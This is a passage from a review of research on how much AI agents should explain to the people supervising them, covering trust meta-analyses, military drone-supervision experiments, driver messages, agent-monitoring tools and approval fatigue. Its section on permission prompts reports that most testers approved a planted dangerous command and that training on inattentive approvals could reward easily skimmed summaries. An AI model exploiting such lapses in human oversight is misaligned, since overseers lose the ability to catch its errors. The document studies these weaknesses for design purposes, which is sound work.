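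*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of people with an above-average explanation would have above-average trust, compared with 44% of the rest. Atf and Lewis also estimate that 78% of the variation among the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The correlation cannot show whether trust is highest at a moderate level of explainability. More importantly, it does not show whether the systems deserved that trust.

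Whether a study finds that transparency raises trust also seems to depend on its method. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a searchable map of research findings, includes 103 claims about transparency and trust from uncontrolled observational studies, and 94 of them say that transparency raises trust. Of 14 claims from controlled experiments, eight report an increase and six report no effect. These counts are rough because several claims can come from the same paper, but they suggest that uncontrolled research makes the link look more reliable than it is.

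*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies of people who made decisions with an AI's help. People performed better with an AI that explained its advice than with no AI, but only a little better than with the AI's advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no clear difference on average.

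### A mathematical model of overload

To explain why the same information sometimes helps and sometimes harms, *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) proposes that explanations can wear down a user's autonomy, meaning their sense of being in control of a decision. An explanation prompts people to question their own judgement: "The AI considered something I didn't, so should I trust myself?" Such questions take up working memory, and when there are too many, people feel less in control and eventually stop engaging.

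The model compares the sense of control to a battery. It starts at 1 and then drifts up or down, with random fluctuations, at a rate that depends on the amount of information, I:

Rate of change = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

The information scale runs from 0 (no explanation) to 5 (as much as possible). At level 1, people's sense of control grows by about 4% every ten minutes (a rate of +0.04). At level 4, it shrinks by about 23% every ten minutes (a rate of −0.26). The rate is zero at about level 1.53, and above that level people gradually lose their sense of control.

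People give up when the battery falls to a limit that depends on their working memory:

Limit = 0.9 − 0.1 × number of items they can hold in mind

Someone who can hold four items gives up at 0.5, which takes about 25 minutes on average at information level 4. Someone who can hold six items lasts about 43 minutes.

Margondai and Mouloua then calculate when a system should provide information. Under their rule, it provides information as fast as possible while the expected benefit of a little more outweighs the harm, and otherwise provides none. The system would therefore explain freely to a rested user who has seen little, and stop when the user is exhausted and has seen a lot. It would also explain more as a deadline approached, because exhaustion would have less time to do harm.

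A simulation compared three policies for how much information the system gives. The proposed rule led to the best decisions, with an average quality of 7.8, but 47% of simulated users still stopped engaging. When the system always gave as much information as possible, decision quality averaged 6.4 and 96% stopped engaging. When it gave none, quality averaged 4.1 and 10% stopped engaging.

These users were all simulated. Margondai and Mouloua ran thousands of simulations of their own equations, and the results matched the formulas they had derived from the same equations. This shows that their calculations were consistent, but it cannot show that people behave this way. They chose the numbers in the equations to fit a general pattern from earlier research. When they published the model in January 2026, tests on people were still under way for four of its five predictions.

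The result the model is meant to explain is also built into it. Its formula makes decision quality rise and then fall as information increases, so a middle level was bound to come out best. It is also unclear where the peak is, because Margondai and Mouloua report that quality is highest at an information level of 2.0, but their formula, quality = 10 × I × exp(−0.04 × I²), peaks at about 3.5.

Their threshold has a similar problem. For the midpoint of a session, they set the level at which the system should stop explaining at about 3.2 − 1.5 × the user's sense of control. That gives 1.7 for a fresh user with a sense of control of 1.0 and 2.3 for a tired user with 0.6. The formula would therefore give the tired user more information, the opposite of the rule they describe.

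Some of the model's assumptions are hard to reconcile with experiments on people. It treats information as a single quantity, but the highlighted maze routes and the written directions contained the same information and had different effects. It also assumes that more mental load makes decisions worse, but the graphs of verbal reasoning increased people's workload and helped them catch errors. Under its equation, people who get no information feel more and more in control indefinitely, but a manager whose agent never explains anything would probably feel less in control after the agent's first strange purchase.

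The idea that people tire of explanations is still plausible, and the model makes it specific enough to test. Researchers could give people the same agent with more or less detailed explanations, ask every few minutes how much control they felt they had, and record when they stopped reading. They would also need to plant errors in the agent's work. Someone might reasonably stop reading after 25 minutes because the agent is reliable, and without planted errors researchers couldn't tell that person from someone who had given up.

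## How much information helps people who supervise robots and vehicles

Researchers have run experiments, often for military projects, on people who supervise robots and drones. The agent usually recommends a plan, and the researchers deliberately make some of its recommendations wrong. This lets them test whether more information helps people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice.

### Three levels of information

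Much of this research uses a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It divides what an agent can show its supervisor into three levels. Level 1 is what the agent is doing and plans to do. Level 2 is its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

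The scheme takes its name from situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. Endsley's 1995 theory divides this into three parts: noticing things, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Each level of the scheme provides the information about the agent that a person needs for one of these parts.

Suppose a mountain rescue coordinator is looking for a missing hiker, and an agent proposes to send drone B even though drone A is closer. Using display ideas that Chen and colleagues collected, the screen might show:

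| Level | On the screen | What the coordinator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dashed line from drone B to the east valley, which turns solid once the coordinator approves it | Where B will search and how it will get there |
| 2 | A faint icon for drone A, which has no thermal camera, and a shaded no-fly zone beside the route | Why the agent chose B, and why the route bends |
| 3 | A battery of 20 blocks with 12 marked for the flight, a red line at the reserve of 5, and a wide margin around the route because of wind | B should return with 8 blocks, but strong wind could leave it with 4 |

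Each level can reveal a different mistake. If a witness saw the hiker in the west valley, the coordinator can tell from the dashed line alone that the plan is wrong. If the authorities lifted the no-fly zone this morning, the coordinator needs level 2 to see that the agent is still avoiding it. A prediction of 8 remaining blocks would look safe if level 3 didn't also show that the wind could push the drone below its reserve.

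Uncertainty is the hardest information to display well. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100, even though it looks like a small improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and pictures instead of bare probabilities, though they found the research on this far from clear.

They do not think every display needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They do not expect transparency always to raise trust, but they expect it to increase workload, because there is more to read, unless the display also saves the operator some calculation.

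### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the scheme on people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because of something the agent didn't know, such as the commander's intentions, but that participants had just learned from messages.

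The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, in text and in a chart of how factors such as speed and coverage had affected its choice. The fullest also listed uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, reports how often participants made the right choice:

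| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Plan A when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Adding reasons raised the rates of accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones by similar amounts, while adding uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad plans. Five of the eight recommendations were right, so these rates mean that participants chose correctly about 68% of the time with the basic display, 80% with reasons, and 86% with both reasons and uncertainty. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 62.5% of the time. Participants did not take longer or report more workload with the fuller displays.

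This is among the best results for transparency in any experiment on reliance, but it depends on how often the agent was wrong. Even with the fullest display, people rejected 11% of good plans. If they behaved the same way with an agent that was right more than 88% of the time, they would make more mistakes than someone who accepted every plan. People would probably reject fewer plans from a better agent, so 88% is only a rough threshold.

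The task also made it easy to act on a doubt, because participants who suspected Plan A was wrong could choose Plan B. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who doubted an answer still had to find the right one.

A later experiment by Stowers and colleagues repeated the task with a different layout and separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), people again performed best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to decide. Bhaskara adds that the display with uncertainty, which may also be the one people performed best with, got the lowest usability ratings, although the early report of the experiment did not include full statistics.

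### Watching a robot without directing it

Information about uncertainty was less useful to people who only had to keep track of an agent. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a simulated robot carry supplies for a squad of soldiers while they also looked out for threats. Each participant used four displays. The second added the robot's reasons, the third its predictions, and the fourth its uncertainty. From time to time the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

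Participants answered the questions about what would happen next better when they could see the robot's predictions. They also understood the robot's reasons better when the display showed both reasons and predictions than when it showed reasons alone. A prediction can clarify a reason. For example, someone who sees that a detour will save fuel can better understand why a robot short of fuel took it. Participants also trusted the robot most when they saw both. The differences were modest, and the choice of display accounted for about 6–10% of the variation in scores and trust ratings.

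Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement in Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment, where participants had no decision to make about the robot. Mercado and colleagues' participants could switch to Plan B when they learned that fog might slow a vehicle. Having a decision to make may explain why the results differed, though the experiments also used different displays and measured different things.

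### One detail too many

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a single extra detail undid the benefit of an explanation. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while they answered radio messages and looked for threats. When something happened on the route, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and participants accepted or rejected it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes six suggestions in each scenario, four of which were right.

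Each participant saw one of three kinds of message:

- No reason: "Change to convoy path recommended"
- A reason: the same message, with "Activity in area: Dense Fog"
- A reason and its age: the same again, with a note that the report was one hour old

In the first experiment, the map showed events on the current route but not on the detour. People who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the other two groups. Those who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those who saw no reason. All three groups rejected good suggestions about equally often, so the people who saw only the reason had not just become more suspicious of all suggestions.

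They also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings, while those who saw the report's age gave it the highest, so these ratings were again a poor indicator of which message worked best.

In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used eye movements to look for the cause. They concluded that people who saw none of the agent's reasoning had probably become complacent, while those who saw the most information were more likely overwhelmed by its amount or type. The amount seems less likely to be the problem, since the report's age added only a few characters. But participants couldn't tell what the age meant, because after an hour the fog might have cleared or spread. The experiment cannot separate the effects of length and ambiguity, because the longest message was also the most ambiguous. Researchers could test this by adding "the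 fog has probably cleared" to the message for one group and the report's age for another.

In a second experiment, the map also showed events on the detour, so people could compare the two routes themselves. Giving a reason then made little difference to complacency. Seeing the report's age still seemed to do harm, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse. People whose questionnaire answers had suggested a tendency towards complacency did worse when they saw RoboLeader's reasoning, while others were less affected.

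An earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, had a similar result. Participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used the most fuel when they saw only the routes and the least when they also saw reasons. Adding a forecast of how each route would affect total fuel use increased the fuel they used. But the displays made no clear difference to battery use, or to the resources people used in a version without the robot, so this is weaker evidence that the forecast did harm.

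### What reviews say about performance and workload

Bhaskara found only five studies to review in 2017. Seeing an agent's reasons generally improved people's performance, but adding more information did not reliably improve it further, and the results for trust and usability were inconsistent. The findings are hard to interpret partly because researchers defined "high" transparency differently. For Mercado and colleagues it meant showing uncertainty, for Selkowitz and colleagues predicted outcomes, and for Wright and colleagues the age of a report.

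Later reviews have been more favourable to transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, describe transparency as a way to let people evaluate the reasoning behind an agent's decisions. The group's 2022 systematic review, and others in 2020 and 2023, linked greater transparency to more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. These results are averages over many tasks and displays, so they are compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that one badly chosen detail did harm.

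None of the three studies that measured workload in Bhaskara's review found that more information increased it, which is surprising because more information should take more effort to read. The studies relied mainly on a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was, and a small study can easily miss a small increase. Mercado and colleagues also collected objective data, which showed no increase either. There are exceptions, such as a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, in which information about a sensor's accuracy helped people identify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload.

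Workload may stay the same because people can read from the display what they would otherwise have to work out in their heads. The rescue coordinator could estimate drone B's remaining battery from its range, the distance and the wind, but reading it from a row of blocks is easier. In another experiment, people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions, and those given more transparent advice used it more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

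Transparency matters most when people are busy or short of time. Tatasciore and Loft point out in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that time pressure can make people use automated advice less accurately and feel that their workload is heavier. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which a scheduling aid marked the reliability of its information in green, yellow or red. When the task became demanding, performance dropped less among people who could see the colours than among those who could not.

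The experiments provide less evidence about Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a rushed operator could do without the agent's reasons. Researchers nearly always added the levels in order, so operators who saw the agent's predictions also had its reasons on the screen. Testing the suggestion would require a display that shows the proposed action and the expected outcome without the reasons.

### Explanations in a moving car

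Drivers have much less time to take in a message than a rescue coordinator does. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres a second. If a recorded voice speaks 150 words a minute, the car covers about 22 metres during "Obstacle ahead" and about 100 metres during "The car is braking because of an obstacle ahead".

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested short spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Just before the car acted, drivers heard how it would act ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Those who heard only how the car would act drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing why, and drove better when they did. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also gave drivers more negative feelings.

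A driver can feel a car brake, so a message about braking adds little, while "Obstacle ahead" helps the driver know where to look. Whether to combine the two messages is a harder choice for designers, because the combination was the safest version but not the most pleasant. Drivers who find a message annoying may turn it off and lose its safety benefit. A short simulator session cannot show how many would turn it off after a month of commuting.

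*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, reports four experiments. Two tested voice alerts in a simulator, and two tested a visual display in a more autonomous car on public roads. In all four, drivers strongly preferred to be kept informed. Advance notice made them less anxious and more alert, but too much information overwhelmed them because they could not process several messages at once.

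The timing of an explanation also matters. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only if an autonomous car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*. An early explanation gives people a chance to prepare or object. But the finding concerns only trust, and an early explanation can be wrong. If a car announces an obstacle that turns out to be a shadow, the driver may brake or swerve unnecessarily.

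Information can also help people decide to do nothing. Some companies employ remote operators who watch driverless vehicles and step in when one gets stuck. A stopped vehicle does not always need help, since it may be waiting at a red light. In an experiment on this job, researchers sometimes removed an alert that normally appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. Operators were more likely to step in without the alert, although the researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. The researchers think clear information about a vehicle's state reassures operators that they can leave it alone.

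### Why some people cope with more information

People in the vehicle-planning experiments handled reasons, predictions and uncertainty without reporting more workload, while people estimating property prices did worst when they saw a formula with eight factors. Training, display design, practice and the relevance of the information could all help explain the difference. Researchers have directly tested display design but have much less evidence about the other three.

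Training is the most obvious explanation. Chess research suggests how it might work, since experts recognise familiar patterns where novices have to work out each position. An experienced drone operator might similarly take in the route, battery and no-fly zone as one familiar situation, which would leave more working memory free.

However, the people who did so well in Mercado and colleagues' experiment were college students playing the role of operators in a simulation. Participants in such experiments do get some preparation. The training materials for Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments fill about 25 pages, far more than the learners in Kizilcec's grading experiment received. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to give the same display to trained and untrained people. Van de Merwe and colleagues recruited 34 professional navigators to interpret information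 from a system that avoids collisions and groundings, but an experiment on professionals alone cannot measure how much their training helped.

The evidence for display design is stronger. Highlighted routes worked better than written directions for the members of the public who took part in the maze experiments, so a good display can help people without professional training. Chen and colleagues also cite several studies in which graphical displays of an agent's abilities and intentions helped operators understand the agent and predict what it would do.

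Graphics can also show too much information. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system. It was meant to be readable at a glance, but they warn that users would have too many combinations to remember and that icons with different meanings could look almost the same.

Practice may matter because people learn where to look. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study completed 24 missions, eight with each display, whereas someone who gets one explanation of one grade cannot become familiar with its layout. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers improved between rounds, but feedback on their earlier solutions may have helped them more than practice did. Comparing people's first and last missions with the same display, without telling them their results, would be a better test of whether practice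 helps.

Researchers have partly tested whether the relevance of information matters. Koo and colleagues compared two short messages about the same event, and drivers did better with the one that pointed to the danger. In Wright and colleagues' experiments, people did worse when they were told the age of the fog report, perhaps because it did not tell them which route to take. Neither result isolates relevance, since the messages differed in other ways. But relevance could explain why the same kind of information helps in one task and not in another. The rescue coordinator needs to know that wind could drain drone B's battery, because that is a reason to send a different drone. If B were the only drone with a thermal camera and had to fly anyway, the warning would matter only for deciding when to call it back.

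## Choosing what to show, to whom and when

A designer deciding how much an agent should explain has to choose what kind of information to show, how much of it to show, when to show it, and whether to show it automatically or only when somebody asks. A good choice on one can't make up for a bad choice on another. For example, a short, relevant warning about a payment is useless if it appears after the agent has paid.

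### What kind of information

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose three kinds of explanation for agents, particularly agents that divide a task among several specialised sub-agents. Suppose a company tells an agent to handle the publicity for a new product. One sub-agent collects press coverage, another drafts letters to journalists and a third publishes posts. The company's publicity manager could then get:

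- an action-process explanation, which covers what the agent did, in what order and why, and which sub-agent took each step
- an uncertainty explanation, which covers what the agent assumed, what it doesn't know and where its work is most likely to be wrong
- a coordination explanation, which covers how the agent divided the task, whether the sub-agents worked independently and how they settled disagreements

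Coordination matters because people tend to believe a conclusion more when several sources agree on it. If three sub-agents each have a 10% chance of error and err independently, all three will be wrong only once in 1,000 cases. If they all rely on the same newspaper article, that could happen once in ten cases, but the manager would see the same agreement.

Jang and Sundar have not tested these explanations on users, and they acknowledge that an agent may not know what it is uncertain about.

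A second program can look for assumptions that the agent has not noticed. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Sidecar, built after interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten of the 12 said they often watched an agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But they mostly found the traces unreadable. One interviewee without a technical background said "I basically trust it" and had given up on evaluating the agent's work.

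Sidecar is a chat panel beside the agent's own chat. It reads the agent's reasoning and output during the run, then lists choices the agent has made that the user's instructions left open, along with ideas the user might want to explore. Users can ask it questions, but it cannot change the agent's work.

Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web applications and half made short videos. On seven-point scales, their median rating for how involved they felt in the agent's work was 5.0 with Sidecar and 3.5 without. Mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.0. Participants welcomed the extra thinking about the task itself, but also spent effort working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

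The right information to show depended on the person. Sidecar flagged to a designer with no coding background that her application needed an algorithm for choosing dishes. This was true, but she had deliberately left that kind of decision to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font.

The trial did not measure whether people caught more mistakes or produced better work with Sidecar. Five participants said they were interested partly because it was new. The comparison condition had no side panel, so the trial cannot separate the effect of listing the agent's decisions from the effect of having a second chat to think in.

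Designers can also tell people what an explanation leaves out, though they may then think less of it. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw which factors most influenced an AI's decision. They rated this explanation as less detailed when a note described its limits, even though the explanation itself was unchanged. Ratings recovered when the system also supplied some of the missing information. An agent that reports "I did not check the refund terms" should therefore link to them.

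### How many alternatives

People who see a single result tend to anchor on it, even if other results would be just as defensible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether it helps to show what else the agent could have done. Their displays, called Agentic Path Maps, show several combinations of choices and the result of each.

The 48 participants knew some statistics, but not enough to devise a full set of alternative analyses. They were asked whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses that experts considered defensible, with results that ranged from a negative effect to a positive one.

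Participants gave their own estimate, reviewed what they understood to be an AI's analysis, and then gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other question, half saw three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest results) and half saw all nine.

| | Several analyses compared with one | Nine analyses compared with three |
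|---|---|---|
| Weight of Advice given to an extreme result | 0.28 lower | 0.08 lower |
| Distance of final estimate from the middle result (standardised) | 0.95 smaller | 0.45 smaller |
| Time spent reviewing | 138 seconds longer | 26 seconds longer |
| Effort due to the task's complexity (scale of 1–9) | 0.67 higher | 0.35 higher |
| Effort due to the presentation (1–9) | 0.41 higher | 0.11 higher |
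| Productive effort, as in learning (1–9) | 0.18 higher | 0.17 lower |

Showing alternatives clearly reduced over-reliance on an extreme result, but it took people more time and mental effort. Going from three alternatives to nine made much less difference. Only about 24 people saw each version, so every estimate in the right-hand column is compatible with no difference. A moderate benefit from the other six alternatives is still possible, but the study gives designers little reason to show nine.

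Participants who saw several analyses changed their estimates, but the range of answers they considered plausible barely widened, even though they had just seen defensible analyses differ on the direction of the effect.

Few people would have thought of the alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis. Ten others wanted to change the variables or the statistical model but did not say how. One of them said they were "rusty" at thinking of suitable methods.

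People who see several results can also pick the one they like. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and four tried to find the single correct analysis, though there wasn't one. Some wanted the AI to recommend one. A recommendation would make the display easier to use but might bring back some of the anchoring.

Showing alternatives probably helps less in ordinary use, because the researchers always chose an extreme result for the single analysis, whereas an agent's single result would often be closer to the middle. The questions also had no correct answer, so over-reliance in this study meant moving towards an extreme rather than accepting a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend alternatives mainly for important tasks that depend on the user's circumstances and involve many criteria. When only one result could be valid, the extra computing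 and reading would be wasted.

### Before, during or after the work

Jang and Sundar recommend showing people the agent's plan before it starts work, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding before it does any harm. But a plan cannot include what the agent has not yet discovered, such as a price list with separate rates for residents.

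Users can catch these later choices if they get information during a run. While the agent was still working, six participants in Pu and colleagues' trial used Sidecar to discover decisions they didn't want. One pointed out that they could then stop a run early and save the cost of finishing it. Participants found suggestions about the next step useful, but found it tiring when suggestions concerned later steps or came too quickly. One described a "loop" in which Sidecar produced a new suggestion before they had finished considering the last one.

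*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes another option, giving people reasons for an AI's answer only when their trust is low. The hypothesis is that this would stop them from rejecting good advice without making them accept much more bad advice. It would work less well if their trust were low because the AI was wrong.

Many agents ask for permission before they act. This informs the user when it matters, but frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent wears out the abilities that supervision requires. The user has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge the safety of each action, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Most requests are routine, so people approve them out of habit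 and don't easily switch back to careful thought when a request needs it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Careful users would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more informative test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

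The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, a safeguard that misses about six in seven obvious dangers is weak.

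Users were much less likely to approve Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. They may have read plans more carefully because plans appear less often, or they may have found more to disagree with. Either way, users seem to make a decision more often when asked about a plan than when asked about a single command.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies. An agent could ask only about consequential actions, such as spending money or deleting files. This would interrupt the user less often, but the agent would have to recognise which actions are consequential. It could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, which makes related actions easier to judge but only suits reversible actions. Before an important decision, it could have the user record their own view before seeing its recommendation, so that they do not anchor on it. An organisation could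 plant known errors in an agent's work to check whether reviewers still notice them, and let reviewers rest when they miss the errors.

They do not think better explanations would be enough, because a tired person is unlikely to examine an explanation any more closely than the action it explains. They also predict that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, approvals from inattentive users will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make it even easier to approve without thinking. They have not tested their remedies together.

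### Who decides what appears

Letting users ask for detail spares them interruptions and reading they don't want. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, recommend revealing a little more with each request. They developed the idea while studying the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up scores for individual words. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating. Another also coloured each word according to its score.

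Before using the program, 74 people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After trying both versions, 37 preferred each. Some found the colours distracting. Others lost confidence when they disagreed with a word's score. One of them had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant.

In a second study with 12 students, half saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One of them wanted to press it again to get bullet points on why the program worked as it did. Springer and Whittaker therefore propose, but did not test, a button that gives one sentence about the method on the first press, the few most influential words on the second, and the remaining words on the third. Further presses could reveal how the developers collected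 their data.

Explanation on request relies on people knowing when to ask. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said it took the whole context of their writing into account, but it added up word scores exactly as the other version did. Nothing about the gauge contradicted their belief, so they had no reason to ask for an explanation. Springer and Whittaker note that people are content with simple and often inaccurate ideas of how a system works unless they care a great deal about the decision or something strange happens.

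Asking people whether they want an explanation reveals little about whether they need one. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out that people tend to accept the offer because there seems to be no downside. The researchers studied 66 people online to look for signs of need in users' behaviour that software could detect instead.

Progressive disclosure, which hides detail behind a button, may not save readers much effort. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people explanations of an AI system's training data. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce their mental load, though it made them feel they had learned more. Participants preferred detailed explanations despite the extra load, and reported more trust and better understanding with them.

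Software can also decide when people need information. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, base the decision on how much the information would improve a person's accuracy:

Value of information = chance of error without it − chance of error with it

Suppose people misjudge one kind of email 30% of the time alone and 10% of the time with an AI's prediction. The value of showing the prediction is 0.20, so the software should show it. If they misjudge another kind 10% of the time alone and 15% with the prediction, the value is −0.05, and the software should withhold it. If the software can show information only a limited number of times, it should choose the cases with the highest positive values. To estimate these values, developers need records of how people decide with and without the information.

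Giacchetta and colleagues had 545 people either look for fraudulent emails or identify objects in blurred images. Participants could see an AI's prediction for at most six or 14 of the 20 items. Some chose when to see it, while software chose for the others. On the images, people were right 80% of the time when the software chose and 77% when they chose themselves. On the emails, there was no clear difference (82% and 83%).

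The software may have lost its advantage on the emails because people resisted help they hadn't asked for. They followed the AI's prediction 96% of the time when they had requested it, but 85% of the time when it appeared without a request. If they had always followed the predictions the software showed them, they would have been right 85% of the time overall. This is only indirect evidence about what agents should explain, because a prediction is not an explanation. But it suggests a trade-off in which people take more notice of information they request, while software may be better at detecting when they need it.

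### A layered display for one purchase

A display for the teacher's aquarium trip could combine these approaches by showing the information most likely to change the decision and leaving the rest for the teacher to request. Suppose the aquarium charges state residents $20 per child and $30 per adult, and everyone else $28 and $40. School groups pay $18 per person if they book 14 days ahead, but the trip is in ten days. For 50 children and six adults, the agent could present four layers:

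1. Result: "56 tickets cost $1,180 if everyone lives in the state. I have not bought them yet."
2. Assumptions: "If nobody lives in the state, the price is $1,640. If you can move the trip back by four days, it is $1,008."
3. Alternatives: the resident, non-resident and school-group bookings side by side, each with its price, conditions and refund terms.
4. Trace: the pages the agent opened, the prices it found, its calculations and the time of each step.

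The first two layers would appear automatically, and the teacher could open the others. The most important assumption belongs in the first sentence because some people read no further. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that people working busy shifts often stopped reading long texts after the first sentence.

To choose which assumptions to show, the agent could multiply the chance that each is wrong by what the mistake would cost:

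| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives in the state | 20% | $460 | $92.00 |
| The date cannot change | 25% | $172 | $43.00 |
| No child will drop out | 50% | $20 | $10.00 |
| The school can avoid the card fee | 10% | $5 | $0.50 |

With a cut-off of $20, the agent would show the first two. The percentages can only be rough guesses, but they don't need to be exact for the ranking. Even if the agent put the chance that the pupils lived elsewhere at only 5%, the expected cost would be $23, still above the cut-off. Noticing the assumption is harder. The agent could look for every option on the booking page that affects the price, then check whether the teacher's request determines which to choose.

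The third layer has three alternatives, in line with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' finding that nine added little. It also includes a saving the teacher might not have thought to ask about. Because this class comes from out of state, moving the trip would save the school $632. A teacher with more questions could ask a contrastive one, such as why the agent chose individual tickets instead of the school-group booking.

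The stakes should affect how much the agent shows and whether it waits for an answer. If the teacher were buying one $30 ticket for a weekend visit, a mistake about residence would cost $10, for an expected loss of $2. The agent could buy the ticket, report it in one line and keep the trace, since further reading would probably not meet the rule for when a check is worthwhile.

If the school's 56 tickets were non-refundable, the agent should stop before paying and ask, "How many of the 56 people live in the state?" This is safer than an "Approve" button because the teacher can't just click and has to supply a fact that the agent lacks. For a $40,000 trip abroad, the school could also follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice and have a second person write down what they expect the trip to cost and include, then review the booking.

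The wording and order of the layers should depend on the user's expertise. A teacher who books this trip every year may need only the result and anything that differs from last year. One who has never booked a group visit may need to know that "resident" refers to where the pupils live, not where the school is. Knowledge of the subject is a better reason to shorten the display than experience with agents, which did not help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study find silent faults.

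Other people at the school would start from a different layer. The finance officer would care less about the teacher's choice of date than about the refund terms and the total for each booking, which are in the third layer. An engineer investigating a surcharge after the trip would open the trace first and look for the step where the agent selected the resident rate.

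## What standards and law treat as enough

The finance officer and the engineer need different information about the same purchase. IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, accounts for such differences by setting requirements for each group of people who need transparency. The IEEE's earlier list named four forms of transparency. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe covers both robots and software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems.

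### Five groups of people

The draft distinguishes five groups:

- users, who need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do next
- bystanders and the general public, who need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects
- safety certifiers, who need evidence that the system works as specified and suits its purpose
- accident investigators, who need a record of the events that led to an accident
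- lawyers and expert witnesses, who need to interpret the investigators' findings and may also ask how the company manages quality and ethical risks

A certifier has to judge how a system will behave in new situations, and may need its source code and enough material to repeat the developer's tests. An investigator wants to know about one past event, and needs a log of what the system did. Most users could do nothing with the source code or the log.

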